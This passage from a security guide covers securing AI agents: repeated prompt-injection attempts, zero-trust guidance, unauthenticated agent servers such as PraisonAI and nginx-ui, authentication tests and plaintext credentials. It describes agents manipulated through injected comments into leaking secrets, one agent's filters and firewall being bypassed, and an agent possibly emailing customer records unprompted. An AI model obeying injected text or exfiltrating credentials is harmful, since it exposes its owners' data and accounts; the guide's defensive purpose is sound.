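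Strictly speaking, an access token is also a probabilistic defence, because an attacker might guess it. But for a random 128-bit token, the chance that one of 100 guesses is right is about 3 in 10 trillion trillion trillion, so the number of attempts is not a practical concern.

The independence assumption leaves out several factors, and they don't all change the attacker's chances in the same direction. If the model reacts to a given text in much the same way each time, sending it again adds little to the chance of success. In the extreme case, one wording in 100 always works and the other 99 never do. An attacker who picks a wording at random and sends it 100 times then has a 1 percent chance of success, not 63 percent. The company may also notice the early failures and block the sender.

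But a competent attacker wouldn't send the same text 100 times. Attackers can vary the wording and learn from what fails, so their attempts improve. They can also test wordings on their own subscription to the same model, and email the company only after finding one that works. The company would then see a single email, with a chance of success that might be far above 1 percent. And since many companies use the same few models, a wording that works against one assistant may work against thousands.

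So 63 percent isn't a forecast for any real system, but the calculation shows that a low failure rate per attempt gives little protection when the attacker chooses the number of attempts. Better models still help, and Clinton reports that the success rate of injection attacks keeps falling, though not to zero.

If the company adds a second model to screen the first one's actions, the benefit depends on whether the two fail independently. If each independently misses 1 percent of attacks, both miss only one in 10,000, and the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 1 percent. But the same text may fool two models with similar training. If they always fail together, that chance is 63 percent, the same as with one model. OpenAI accordingly treats a review model as advisory and advises against making it the only protection against an effect that must never happen automatically.

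Invariant Labs' demonstration illustrates the third premise, since the agent leaked its user's salary with a valid token. Resilient Cyber points out that this can happen even without an attacker, because an agent allowed to read a customer database and send email could follow an odd chain of reasoning and email the records to an outsider.

The conclusion also assumes, usually without saying so, that a single successful attack would do serious harm. If an agent only sorts holiday photos and the owner has a backup, 63 percent may be acceptable. The argument also doesn't rule out withholding access. It shows that an agent which reads strangers' text and holds valuable access needs outside checks, but not that those checks will be good enough.

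### Two sets of guidance from May 2026

Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) announced a guide that sorts controls into three tiers by a company's maturity and risk tolerance. The announcement calls the tiers Foundation, Advanced and Optimized. But Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026), a summary by a company that sells access software, lists Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced, and quotes a sentence from the guide that uses those names. Resilient Cyber also refers to an Enterprise tier. The announcement and the guide apparently don't match, which matters to buyers because "Advanced" is the middle tier in one and the top tier in the other.

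The lowest tier is fairly demanding. According to Pomerium, it requires short-lived tokens, permissions that deny by default, and a cryptographic identity for each agent rather than just a label. A company that still uses static API keys has a known gap even if it replaces them regularly. The middle tier adds a separate sandbox for each agent, among other things, and the top tier adds identities held in secure hardware.

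Continuous authorization, which checks permission at every action instead of once per session, also appears only in the top tier. Pomerium calls that tier aspirational for most organisations. This placement is odd if the argument for zero trust is right, because a check at the start of a session happens before the assistant opens any email and can't take account of what an email later makes the assistant do.

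Another test in the guide is whether a control makes an attack impossible or just tedious. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) explains that some controls work mainly through friction, such as unusual port numbers, rate limits and login codes sent by text message. They deter a human attacker who gets bored or has easier targets, but an attacker with AI agents can get through the tedious steps. Anthropic prefers credentials tied to hardware, tokens that expire, and the absence of a network path. For instance, moving the assistant's control page to an unusual port would only make the page tedious to find, whereas taking it off the public internet removes the path.

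*Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, a mostly hostile review, calls this test the most useful part of the guide, but adds that attackers pay for their models too and have limited budgets. The distinction between impossible and tedious is also less clear than it seems. A stolen token that expires in an hour still works until then. A rate limit only delays someone who is guessing passwords, but it caps how many emails a manipulated assistant can send in a day. It's therefore better to ask which effects a control rules out than to sort controls into two permanent groups.

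The same review criticises the guide for naming no authors, citing no sources and containing errors, including a history of zero trust that starts with a 1994 doctoral thesis and omits both the Jericho Forum and Kindervag. It still judges the security content competent. The historical errors don't affect whether expiring tokens work, but the guide is best read as advice from a knowledgeable company with products to sell.

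The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its Five Eyes partners, which don't sell agents, give stricter guidance. They want a central component to verify identity and authorization for each request, and they don't reserve this for the most mature organisations. They also say each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, and systems should refuse any agent or key that isn't in a trusted registry. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action requires human approval. In uncertain situations, the agent should stop and refer the matter to a person. The agencies also recommend aligning these controls with NIST's zero trust publication and treating agent security as part of ordinary cybersecurity, not a separate discipline.

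The agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk work, so it isn't clear why they also call for rules on approving system resets and the deletion of critical records. They may expect agents to move beyond their approved tasks, since they ask for controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk tasks from taking on riskier ones by itself, as Anthropic's incident agent did in a small way. They may also expect many organisations to ignore the limit. If it were applied literally, the company's assistant would lose its cloud key and probably its access to the mailbox.

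### Objections

Critics say that zero trust verifies identity, while the trouble with agents is what they do once verified. The Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Enforcing Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Framework* argues that once agents carry out actions, security teams need more than authentication and access control. Anthropic accepts that traditional access controls won't stop an agent from misusing permissions it legitimately has. The problem is older than agents, since Rose and colleagues list stolen credentials and insiders among the threats to a zero trust system.

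Authorization can examine the action as well as the identity. A rule can compare a reply's recipient with the person who wrote in, much as Invariant Labs' rule compares repositories. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a software security organisation, promotes least agency, a principle that limits how much an agent can decide to do as well as what it can access. For example, Resilient Cyber suggests giving an agent a form for a few fixed database queries instead of letting it write its own.

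These rules are a proxy for intention, and they catch only what somebody anticipated. If a customer asks for another customer's correspondence, the rule about recipients allows the reply because it goes to the person who wrote in. A mail tool that can open only the current customer's messages would prevent the leak, but the owner has to foresee the problem and find or build such a tool. The objection therefore holds for every harmful action that the rules cannot distinguish from a legitimate one. For those actions, the owner can require a person's approval, withhold the access or accept the risk.

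A second complaint is that "zero trust" has become a sales term. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* dates this to around 2015, when practically every security vendor began to offer it. The complaint is fair, but it applies to the label, not the principles. Rose and colleagues warned in 2020 that an organisation can't get to zero trust simply by replacing its technology. A buyer can ignore the label and ask what the product does. Does the service refuse a request from the company's own server if it has no valid token? Can the agent edit the rules that apply to it? Do requests go through or stop when the component that makes access decisions is down? If the supplier can't demonstrate the answers, the product isn't zero trust.

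The objection about cost is the most serious for small users. Anthropic itself describes full zero trust as a multi-year program. Resilient Cyber reports that most organisations are near the bottom of the US government's four-stage maturity scale even for people and conventional software, before they add agents. One person with an assistant at home isn't going to run a certificate authority, and shouldn't, because much of the machinery of zero trust exists to manage many users, machines and services, and a household has few. A household is also where OpenClaw's trusted-operator model fits best.

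But prompt injection doesn't depend on how many people share an agent. A home assistant that reads its owner's email is as exposed to strangers as a company's assistant. The easiest parts of zero trust cover much of this risk. The owner can keep the control interface off the internet, give the agent its own account on the computer, choose read-only access where a service offers it, and set a spending limit. The mail provider or code host then enforces many of the restrictions at no extra cost. For people without a security team, Anthropic recommends automatic updates, passkeys or hardware security keys, and managed services instead of self-hosted ones.

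The small software company can do the same, and should start by taking away the administrator's key, which the assistant doesn't need for answering customers or proposing code changes. Restricting the mailbox is harder because the assistant needs it to do its job. For a personal agent that handles email and also searches the web, Clinton suggests letting it write drafts by default but requiring a person to send them. This takes a few seconds per message and blocks the most obvious way for private data to leak. Web searches can also leak data, since an agent can put information in a search query or a web address, so someone with a very sensitive mailbox may still prefer not to give the agent access to it.

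## Turning authentication on and testing that it holds

Even when an assistant's permissions are narrow, its control page needs a login to keep strangers out. Agent frameworks keep shipping without a login, or with one that lets everyone in, so the owner has to turn authentication on and then check that the server refuses strangers.

### How a control interface ends up open

Sometimes a line in the program's source code sets authentication to "false", and the server accepts everyone until somebody edits that line. PraisonAI, an open-source framework for running teams of agents, shipped with such a line until May 2026.

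Sometimes the protocol lets the developer decide whether to require authentication. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) sets the current rules for MCP servers that clients reach over the web. A server "should" authenticate all connections, and a local server "should" accept connections only from its own machine. In standards documents, "should" means that a developer may do otherwise for a good reason, while "must" allows no exceptions. The first protection listed is a "must", and it requires the server to check the Origin header, in which a browser names the website behind a request.

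A check can also fail open, meaning it lets requests through when something it needs is missing or broken. If the code looks up each token in a database and treats a database error as approval, an outage lets every request through. An empty list had the same effect in nginx-ui, a web interface for managing Nginx servers. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33032* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, nginx-ui had two MCP addresses. One required a login and a caller on a list of permitted IP addresses. The other checked only the list, which was empty by default, and nginx-ui treated an empty list as permitting everyone. Anyone who could reach the second address could use all the tools and take over the web server. The security company Rapid7 dates the patch to 15 March 2026. SC Media reports that Recorded Future, which tracks attackers' activity, listed the flaw as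 actively exploited in its review of that month.

Other servers skip the login for any caller that seems to be on the same machine, which can include a web browser running a malicious site's script. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-66416* describes how such a site could use a technique called DNS rebinding to send requests to a local MCP server built with the official Python toolkit. When the user opens the website, its domain name first points to the attacker's server and then, moments later, to the user's own computer. The browser treats both as the same site, so it lets the page's script talk to the local MCP server, and the requests appear to come from a local caller. The server can detect the attack by checking the Origin header, which still carries the malicious site's name. According to GitLab, the toolkit turned this protection on by default for ordinary local servers in version 1.23.0. OSV's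 *PYSEC-2026-3483* records that the check was still missing from an old connection type that was never part of the MCP standard, though this affected only developers who had added that connection type themselves.

A reverse proxy causes a similar problem. It forwards requests from the internet to another program, often on the same machine, so a stranger's request can look local to that program. OpenClaw had a flaw of this kind.

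The last cause is the address on which the server listens. A program that listens on 127.0.0.1, also called localhost or loopback, accepts connections only from its own machine. One that listens on 0.0.0.0 accepts them on every network the machine is connected to. On a laptop at home, usually only the other devices in the house can connect, because the router blocks the rest. On the company's rented server, which has a public address, anyone on the internet can connect unless a firewall blocks them. Many frameworks use 0.0.0.0 by default because it makes the program reachable from a phone, a colleague's computer or another container without further configuration.

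### PraisonAI's disabled login

PraisonAI combined two of these causes in one file. OSV's *GHSA-6rmh-7xcm-cpxj* (2026), a copy of the project's own advisory, describes a vulnerability (CVE-2026-44338) in an old API server that the project still shipped. The file set AUTH_ENABLED to False and AUTH_TOKEN to None. Both protected routes (the addresses to which callers send requests) called a function named check_auth() before doing anything else, so a programmer who skimmed the code would have seen a check on each. But the function returned True whenever authentication was off, which let every caller through. When started directly, the server listened on 0.0.0.0, port 8080.

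The flaw affected more than 300 releases, from 2.5.6 to 4.6.33, and PraisonAI fixed it in 4.6.34. Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-44338*, a report from the security company Sysdig, points out that 4.6.33 was the newest release on the main Python package repository when the advisory came out. So up-to-date installations were vulnerable too. A newer command for starting the agents was safer because it listened only on the local machine and could require a key. However, the sample configuration that PraisonAI generated for deployments recommended listening on 0.0.0.0 with the login off.

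A caller without a token could do two things:

- A request to the route /agents returned the name of the configuration file and a list of the agents.
- A request to /chat ran the workflow that the owner had defined in that file and returned the result.

The server ignored the text of the caller's message, so a stranger could start the owner's workflow as often as they liked but couldn't give the agents new instructions. The harm depends on what the workflow does. Repeatedly running one that summarises the news would run up a bill with the model provider, while one that writes to every customer with an unpaid invoice would also contact them again on each run. Clark expects the bill to be the easiest damage to cause, but adds that PraisonAI workflows commonly include tools for running code, reading and writing files, and fetching web pages.

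GitHub published the advisory at 13:56 UTC on 11 May 2026. Sysdig runs monitoring systems at several cloud providers to measure how soon attackers react to such announcements. Starting at 17:32, a scanner sent one of these systems about 70 generic requests in 50 seconds. Eight minutes later it made a second pass aimed at AI agents, in which it requested /agents without a token and identified itself as "CVE-Detector/1.0". That request came at 17:40:55, 3 hours and 44 minutes after the advisory.

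The scanner never called /chat. Clark thinks it was checking which servers were vulnerable so that another tool could come back for them. That is plausible, but Sysdig saw only reconnaissance by one scanner from one address, so the "rapid exploitation" in the report's title somewhat overstates what happened. The 3 hours and 44 minutes also depends on when you start counting. According to OSV's entry, the US National Vulnerability Database had published the vulnerability on 8 May, so whoever ran the scanner may have had three days, though even that is too short a window for a small company that installs updates once a month.

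It's also hard to find out afterwards whether anyone got in. Clark warns that the application's logs show no difference between legitimate requests and successful ones without a token, because the server didn't record that the token was missing. He recommends checking the model provider's bills from 11 May onward and replacing every credential mentioned in the workflow file. Owners should probably check bills from before 11 May too, since the server had been open for hundreds of releases before anyone published an advisory.

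### A repair that missed a server

PraisonAI includes several other servers, and fixing one didn't fix the rest. GCVE's *GHSA-pm96-6xpr-978x* (2026), an April advisory, covers AgentOS, a component for deploying agents as a web service. It describes a moderate flaw that let strangers read the agents' names, roles and the first 100 characters of their instructions, and lists 4.5.128 as the fixed version.

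A later advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3507* (2026), shows that AgentOS still lacked authentication in 4.5.128 and in every later version tested, up to 4.6.57. AgentOS listened on 0.0.0.0 by default and had no setting to require a login. Unlike the old API server, it also passed the caller's message to the agent, so a stranger could give the agent orders and use its tools, its memory and any private information it had. GitLab's *GHSA-892r-p3jq-jp24* (2026) dates the advisory to 18 June and lists 4.6.59 as the fixed version. An owner who ran AgentOS and upgraded to 4.6.34 in May, as advised, still had an open control interface.

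The researchers replaced the real agent with a stub that only wrote each message it received to a temporary file. Then they sent the server one message with no token and one with a wrong token. The server returned code 200 (success) for both, and both messages appeared in the file, which showed that the stub had run each time. As a control, they tested a PraisonAI server that the project had already fixed. It returned 401 (unauthorized) with no token or a wrong one, and 200 with the right one.

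On the same day in June, GitLab's database listed a JavaScript version of AgentOS with the same omission (GitLab's *GHSA-9752-mhqh-h34f* (2026)) and an interface, also without a login, for running agents as background jobs (GitLab's *GHSA-fq2m-6wqh-x44g* (2026)). PraisonAI isn't necessarily worse than its competitors, because once one researcher finds a flaw of this kind, others look for more in the same code, and projects that nobody examines have no advisories. But the series does show that adding a missing login to one server may leave others in the same project without one.

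### Open and exposed

The worst combination is a server with no login on a public address. A server with no login that listens only on the local machine is a risk mainly to people who later change the address, and one that is reachable from the internet may be fine if its login is sound. Software differs in whether its default settings include no login, a public address, or both.

In May 2026, Microsoft published findings from its cloud security product, Defender for Cloud, about AI software run on Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many machines. Microsoft looked at three products in detail.

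The official installation package for Mage AI, a platform for building data and AI pipelines, put the platform's web page on the internet with no login. The page could run shell commands, and by default the account behind it had close to administrator rights over the whole cluster of machines. Microsoft saw attackers exploit this setup. After Microsoft reported the problem, Mage AI turned authentication on by default.

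kagent is a framework for running agents that manage Kubernetes itself. It has no login by default, but its installer doesn't put it on the internet. If an owner does, anonymous visitors can ask its agents to start new programs with high privileges or to hand over the keys for AI services. AutoGen Studio, Microsoft's own tool for designing teams of agents, also has no login and no public address by default. Microsoft shows a publicly exposed copy displaying its API keys in plaintext, so at least one owner had changed the second default without fixing the first.

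| Software | Login by default | Reachable from the internet by default | Reported attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mage AI | No, until Microsoft reported it | Yes, with the official Kubernetes package | Active exploitation |
| kagent | No | No | None in Microsoft's findings |
| AutoGen Studio | No | No | None in Microsoft's findings |
| PraisonAI's old API server | No, until 4.6.34 | It listened on every interface, so this depended on the firewall | A scanner looking for vulnerable servers |
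| nginx-ui's second MCP address | No, until the patch | This depended on where the owner ran it | Active exploitation |

Microsoft also reports that 15 percent of remote MCP servers are "severely insecure" and give unauthenticated callers access to sensitive internal data and operations. The tools it found behind such servers included ticketing systems, personnel systems and private code repositories. As in Hardy's confused deputy problem, the servers carried out each request with their own permissions rather than the caller's, but here the caller didn't have to trick them.

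The figure is probably the best available, but it comes from Microsoft's customers, who may be more careful than average because they pay for a security product, or less careful because they put AI services on the internet early. Microsoft doesn't give the number of servers or explain what makes one "severely" insecure, and it sells the tool that finds them. The figure covers only remote MCP servers, not those that people run on their own laptops, and it doesn't mean that 15 percent have been attacked.

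### Why developers ship open defaults

Leaving authentication off by default makes a framework easier to try. Someone who is trying out three frameworks in an afternoon will keep the one that works at once, and a login is one more thing that can go wrong. Corgea's *PraisonAI `deploy --type api` emits a Flask server with authentication disabled* describes how a user who followed PraisonAI's documented quick start typed one command and got a working server with the login off and no warning about it. PraisonAI had a setting to turn the login on, but users had to know about it. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-47393* gives 4.6.40 as the version that fixed this, six version numbers after the fix for the old API server.

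Developers also tend to picture the program on their own laptop, where a login protects against little besides malicious websites and other programs on the same machine. That is a fair assumption for a prototype, but prototypes that work get put into real use. The company's owner might try the assistant on a laptop and then copy its configuration to a rented server, where the same settings can leave it open to anyone who can reach it over the network. Microsoft suggests that the rush to deploy AI, and code that AI tools write with weak security practices, make this worse. The mistake is older than agents. Databases such as MongoDB once shipped without passwords, and attackers wiped thousands of exposed copies, often leaving a ransom note.

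The standard answer is fail-safe defaults, one of eight principles for designing secure systems that Saltzer and Schroeder list in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). The principle is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", so the system refuses access by default and grants it only under specified conditions. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965.

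They argue that a bug in a mechanism that grants permission tends to lock out people who should get in, and they complain. A bug in a mechanism that excludes people tends to let in those it should keep out, which "may go unnoticed in normal use". If the login on PraisonAI's server had been on by default and broken, the first user would have noticed within a minute. With the login off, everything worked for the owner through more than 300 releases, and it would have worked equally well for strangers.

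Another of the eight principles is that the system must check every access to every object, and Saltzer and Schroeder explicitly include start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Several agent frameworks fail this requirement because a check that works in normal operation may stop working after a restart if a setting is missing.

Developers could rightly object that users who find security annoying will turn it off. Saltzer and Schroeder also include ease of use on their list, so that people apply the protection "routinely and automatically". PraisonAI handled this badly. According to GitLab's *GHSA-8ccj-p46r-jwqq* (2026), one of its servers had a setting that turned off all authentication for running an agent, and the program's error messages suggested using it. Someone whose server wouldn't start could clear the error by pasting the setting into a configuration file. The project closed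 this bypass in version 4.6.61.

A secure default can still be easy to use. The program can generate a random token when it first starts and print it in the terminal for the owner to paste into the login page. This adds perhaps ten seconds to the quick start. Mage AI and the MCP toolkit both changed their defaults after somebody reported a problem, so software that people already use can make this change.

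### Closing the interface

The procedure for the company's assistant has four steps. Their order matters because the early steps reduce the risk while the owner works on the later ones.

1. **List what listens.** On Linux, the command `ss -tlnp` shows the programs that accept network connections and the address each one uses. The owner should look for 0.0.0.0, an asterisk or [::], all of which mean every interface. There may be surprises, such as a test server from last month. Containers need a separate look, because Docker, the usual tool for running them, publishes a port on every interface unless told otherwise. On Kubernetes, the services to look for are those of type LoadBalancer, which is how Mage AI ended up on the internet.
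2. **Bind each one to the local machine.** This means changing 0.0.0.0 to 127.0.0.1 in the configuration. The owner can still reach the control page from home through an SSH tunnel, which carries the connection over an encrypted login to the server, or through a private network. It's worth closing the port in the hosting company's firewall too, in case an update restores the old address.
3. **Require a login everywhere, including on local servers.** The token should be long, random and different from every other credential. A local server needs one because a malicious website, a reverse proxy or a program that came with a library can all appear as local callers.
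4. **Make the server refuse to start without a login.** If the token is missing, the program should stop with an error and not fall back to accepting everyone.

The June advisory on AgentOS suggests a slightly softer version of the last step. The server would refuse to start on any non-local address unless it has a login or the developer has explicitly chosen an unsafe mode. This is a reasonable compromise, but the setting advertised in PraisonAI's error message shows what can happen to an unsafe mode. Restricting that mode to 127.0.0.1 would be safer.

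The refusal should also sit in the code that opens the port, not in the commands that call it, because some commands may lack the check. According to another of GitLab's entries on PraisonAI, the project had two versions of a command for serving its agent "recipes". The older one refused to start on a public address without a login, but the installed one had no such rule. If the framework has no refusal of its own, the owner can write a short start script that checks for the token. The script confirms only that the token exists, however, and the server may still ignore it.

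### The tests

A server can ignore its authentication settings, so reading the configuration isn't enough to show that authentication works. OSV's *CVE-2026-55528* (2026) describes another PraisonAI component, AgentServer, which let the owner set a token but never checked it on any route. The configuration file would have looked correct, but a request without the token would have revealed the problem.

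It's best to run the tests on a copy with a harmless agent, as the AgentOS researchers did, because a request that gets through may start real work. If that isn't possible, the owner can test a route that only reads data, such as a list of agents. `curl -i` prints the status code that the server returns.

| Test | Expected result | Sign of a problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Send a request without a token from another machine, on a different network | No connection if the interface is meant to be local; otherwise 401 | 200 |
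| Send a request without a token from the server itself | 401 | 200, which means the server trusts local callers |
| Send a request with a made-up token | 401 | 200 |
| Send a request with an expired or revoked token | 401 | 200 |
| Send a request with the right token | 200 | 401, in which case the earlier refusals may only mean that the server is broken |
| Send the right token with an unknown website in the Origin header | 403 from an MCP server | 200 |
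| Send a request without a token through the reverse proxy, if there is one | 401 | 200 |
| Remove the login setting and restart | The server doesn't start, or returns 401 to everyone | The server starts and returns 200 |

Testing with a made-up token is useful because a server can refuse requests without a token and still accept a false one. *CVE-2026-34953* (2026), from INCIBE, the Spanish national cybersecurity institute, describes such a flaw in PraisonAI's MCP server. The server kept a list of known tokens, empty by default, and treated any token not on the list as valid, so a caller with any made-up token got full access to every tool. The project fixed this in version 4.5.97.

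Repeating the test after a restart is the step people are most likely to skip. OSV's *CVE-2026-47396* (2026) describes a PraisonAI server whose authentication check worked only if a setting called CALL_SERVER_TOKEN had a value. Without one, the check approved everyone, and callers could read the agents' instructions, run the agents or remove them. The server also listened on all network interfaces (0.0.0.0). An owner could have tested it with the token set, moved it to a new machine without copying the token, and opened it to the internet without seeing an error. PraisonAI fixed the check in version 4.6.40. The owner should close the firewall before testing, because the server is open if the check fails.

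Tests should cover a blank token as well as a missing one. The code that Corgea quotes from PraisonAI's generated server compared the token in the request with the one in the configuration, and treated a missing token in the request as blank text. If an owner had turned authentication on but left the configured token blank, the server would have accepted a request with no token.

Each test applies to every route and every server, not just the login page. An application may show a login form in the browser while its API accepts requests from anyone. In nginx-ui, one MCP address required a login and another did not. The Pluto Security researchers who found that flaw concluded that every MCP address must inherit the application's full authentication, according to SC Media.

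A rejected request doesn't always show that authentication is working. A 404 usually means the tester got the address wrong, and a 400 means the server rejected the request as malformed, perhaps before checking for a token. MCP servers are particularly likely to return 400 because the current rules require several headers on each request, such as one that names the protocol version. The simplest way to avoid this confusion is to start from a request that works with the right token and change one thing at a time.

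The owner should repeat the tests after every update and configuration change, and a developer can add them to the automatic checks that run before each release. Checking the version number is a poor substitute for sending the owner's server a request without a token. The supposed fix for AgentOS didn't work, and sources disagree about which versions of nginx-ui are safe. OSV lists 2.3.5 and everything before it as vulnerable, while SC Media passes on advice to install 2.3.4 or later.

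If a machine on the internet answers that request with a 200, the owner should assume that someone else has already sent it too. The owner should first take the assistant's control page offline, then replace every credential the assistant could reach.

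## Finding plaintext credentials and removing them from the agent's reach

The owner has to find every credential the assistant can reach before replacing them all. The owner put four on the server deliberately, for the mailbox, the repositories, the cloud account and the model API. By now there are probably copies of each elsewhere, along with a few credentials the owner has forgotten. Most will be in plaintext, so anyone who can read them can use them.

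### Where secrets end up

Many plaintext credentials start in a configuration file. Some services don't support OAuth, so the MCP servers that connect to them need a long-lived API key. The security company Trail of Bits reports in *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) that most MCP servers receive their credentials as command-line arguments or environment variables, often from a configuration file that the host application manages. The company saw this pattern in the official servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab.

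Users learn from setup guides to store credentials in plaintext. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), an annual report from a company that sells secret scanners, describes popular quick-start instructions that put API keys and database passwords in the configuration file. Users then commit the file to a repository along with their code.

From there, secrets spread to places where few people would look for them:

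| Place | How a secret gets there | Who can read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Configuration file | The owner follows a setup guide | Every program under the same account, and other users if the file's permissions are loose |
| Command line | The framework passes a key to a tool when it starts the tool | On a standard Linux system, every user of the machine |
| Environment variable | The framework or the owner's shell settings define it | The program, anything it starts, and other programs under the same account |
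| Code history | Somebody commits a key and deletes it later | Everyone who can copy the repository, because Git keeps old versions |
| Container image | The build copies a configuration file into the image | Everyone who can download the image |
| Logs | A tool records a complete request or error message | Everyone with access to the logs, often including the agent |
| Transcript | The agent opens a file that contains a key, or the owner pastes one into the chat | The model provider and anyone who can open the saved conversation |
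| Agent's memory | The agent writes down a key for later | The agent in every later session, and programs under the same account |
| The prompt | The owner writes a key into the standing instructions | The model on every call, and anyone who can get the model to repeat it |
| Team chat and tickets | A colleague pastes a key during an outage | Everyone in the channel, and the agent if it reads the channel |

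The prompt is the worst of these places to store a credential, because a stranger can then get it by asking unless the model refuses.

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) reports on an audit of nine agents at a healthcare technology company. One agent's shell settings contained 12 API keys, including a GitHub token and the credentials for its model provider. Another agent kept all its credentials in a file that every user of the machine could read.

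Deleting a key from one file rarely removes it from the machine. GitGuardian analysed data that the Shai-Hulud 2 malware stole from 6,943 machines. On average, each credential that still worked appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as shell settings, build output and tool caches. The malware didn't search agents' memory folders, so GitGuardian thinks the real number of secrets is higher.

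Some copies of credentials aren't on the owner's machines. Okta's *Threat Research* points out that a customer who connects Microsoft's Copilot to another company's security product has to give Copilot a credential, which Microsoft stores on its servers. The owner can't scan those servers, but can list the connection and revoke it.

### How common the problem is

*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), published in October for the security company Astrix, surveys open-source MCP servers. The researchers downloaded the README files of 5,205 GitHub repositories and had a language model classify them. They report that 88 percent of the servers need credentials. About 53 percent rely on static ones, meaning API keys or personal access tokens that rarely change, and 8.5 percent use OAuth. For another 26.4 percent, the language model couldn't determine the type. Of the servers that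 use API keys, 79 percent get them from environment variables.

The survey examined documentation, not code, and Skverer warns that the model probably made mistakes even on whether a server needs credentials. About 30 percent of the downloaded repositories did not contain a real server, so the percentages probably describe around 3,700 servers instead of 5,205. The main finding would hold even if every server of unknown type used OAuth, because OAuth's share would then be 35 percent, well below that of static credentials. The survey is over a year old, and OAuth may have become more common since.

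GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub in 2025. Of these, 2,117 (8.8 percent) worked when GitGuardian detected them. We can't tell from this how likely a configuration file is to contain a secret, because GitGuardian doesn't report how many files it examined. The other 91 percent of the secrets were not all harmless. Some had presumably expired, but others couldn't be checked because many services offer no automatic way to test a credential.

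GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2 percent of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6 percent of public ones, probably because people take less care when they don't expect strangers to look. Of the incidents it recorded inside companies in 2025, 28 percent came entirely from tools like Slack and Jira rather than from code. Agents often have access to both internal repositories and these tools.

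Agents also add to the leaks. During 2025, 3.2 percent of public code changes that credited Claude Code as co-author contained a secret, compared with 1.5 percent of all public changes. The gap had nearly closed by December, so the full-year figures are weak evidence about current models.

People also leave leaked credentials in use for years. When GitGuardian retested a set of credentials that had worked in 2022, more than 64 percent still worked in January 2026.

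### The Nx packages

Nx is a software build tool with about six million installs a week. On 26 August 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of it on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025) is the project's own account of the attack. Nx kept a long-lived npm publishing token among its GitHub repository's secrets. One automated workflow treated the title of a proposed change as code, and anyone could propose a change. The workflow also had permission to write to the repository because of an old default setting. The attacker used the workflow to get the token, which could be used to publish from outside Nx's release process.

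The malicious packages stayed available for four hours. On each machine that installed one, a script collected environment variables, tokens and sensitive files, and posted them to a public repository under the victim's GitHub account. GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity attack inside the credential leak* (2025) reports 2,349 different credentials from 1,079 machines, a figure based on the number of repositories. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* notes that some victims had more than one repository. Wiz, a cloud security company, puts the total number of affected users above 1,700.

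The project and its users had each made the mistake of leaving a credential where someone else's code could read it, and those credentials worked from anywhere.

The script also tried to use AI coding tools on the victims' machines to find and list sensitive files. This added little, though it attracted a lot of attention. GitGuardian found that the tools had produced the list on only 95 of the 366 machines where the script tried, and that many had refused. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the 20,000 files that the AI search turned up. The refusals are encouraging, but they did not stop the rest of the script, which read tokens and environment variables without using a model.

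GitHub soon took down the repositories containing the stolen data, but more than 24 hours later, almost 90 percent of the stolen GitHub tokens that Wiz checked still worked. Attackers used stolen tokens to make victims' private repositories public (over 6,700 by Wiz's count and 10,767 by GitGuardian's), which exposed more credentials. The share of working tokens fell to about 5 percent only after GitHub revoked them in bulk.

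Nx no longer stores a publishing token. Instead, the npm registry verifies that each release request comes from Nx's own build process, and a person has to approve each release.

### Comment and Control

The second case was a demonstration by researchers, not a crime. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes how Aonan Guan, a security engineer, and two Johns Hopkins University researchers got three coding agents to disclose credentials. Guan published the post *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* on 15 April 2026.

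The agents ran in GitHub Actions, a service that starts automated workflows when something happens in a repository. They read titles and comments that outsiders can write, and they could run commands in an environment that contained API keys and access tokens. Guan thinks this combination is the real cause, and expects the same problem in any agent that combines strangers' text, powerful tools and secrets, including agents that handle email.

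All three companies confirmed the findings. Anthropic rated the problem critical and blocked one tool. Google added warnings to the agent's instructions. GitHub called the problem a known limitation of the architecture. Guan objects that Anthropic's and Google's changes leave the design as it was, which seems right, since neither moves the secrets. GitHub's agent also had a filtered environment and a network firewall, but the researchers got past both.

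The design is still common. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (November 2026) describes agents that run in build workflows, where the environment often includes tokens and secrets. Any account can start many of the agents on GitHub with an action as simple as opening an issue.

### Encryption at rest and Base64

An owner may respond to these cases by encrypting the configuration file. This is called encryption at rest, and it protects the data while nobody is using it. Someone who steals the disk or finds an old backup can't read the file unless the decryption key is there too.

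But the assistant needs the mailbox token several times an hour, even at night, when nobody is there to type a passphrase, so the server must be able to decrypt the file by itself. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) argues that a secret is most vulnerable when it is used, because encryption at rest no longer protects it. If the assistant runs under the account that decrypts the file, it can read the decryption key or run the same decryption program. An attacker who controls the assistant can then get the token in plaintext, however strong the encryption is.

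Some tools move plaintext secrets without eliminating them. Along with its survey, Astrix released a wrapper that fetches a secret from an encrypted vault and starts the MCP server with the secret in its environment variables. This is an improvement because it keeps the secret out of configuration files, but other programs running under the server's account can still read it while the server runs. Skverer's claim that the wrapper leaves no exposed secrets on the machine is therefore too strong.

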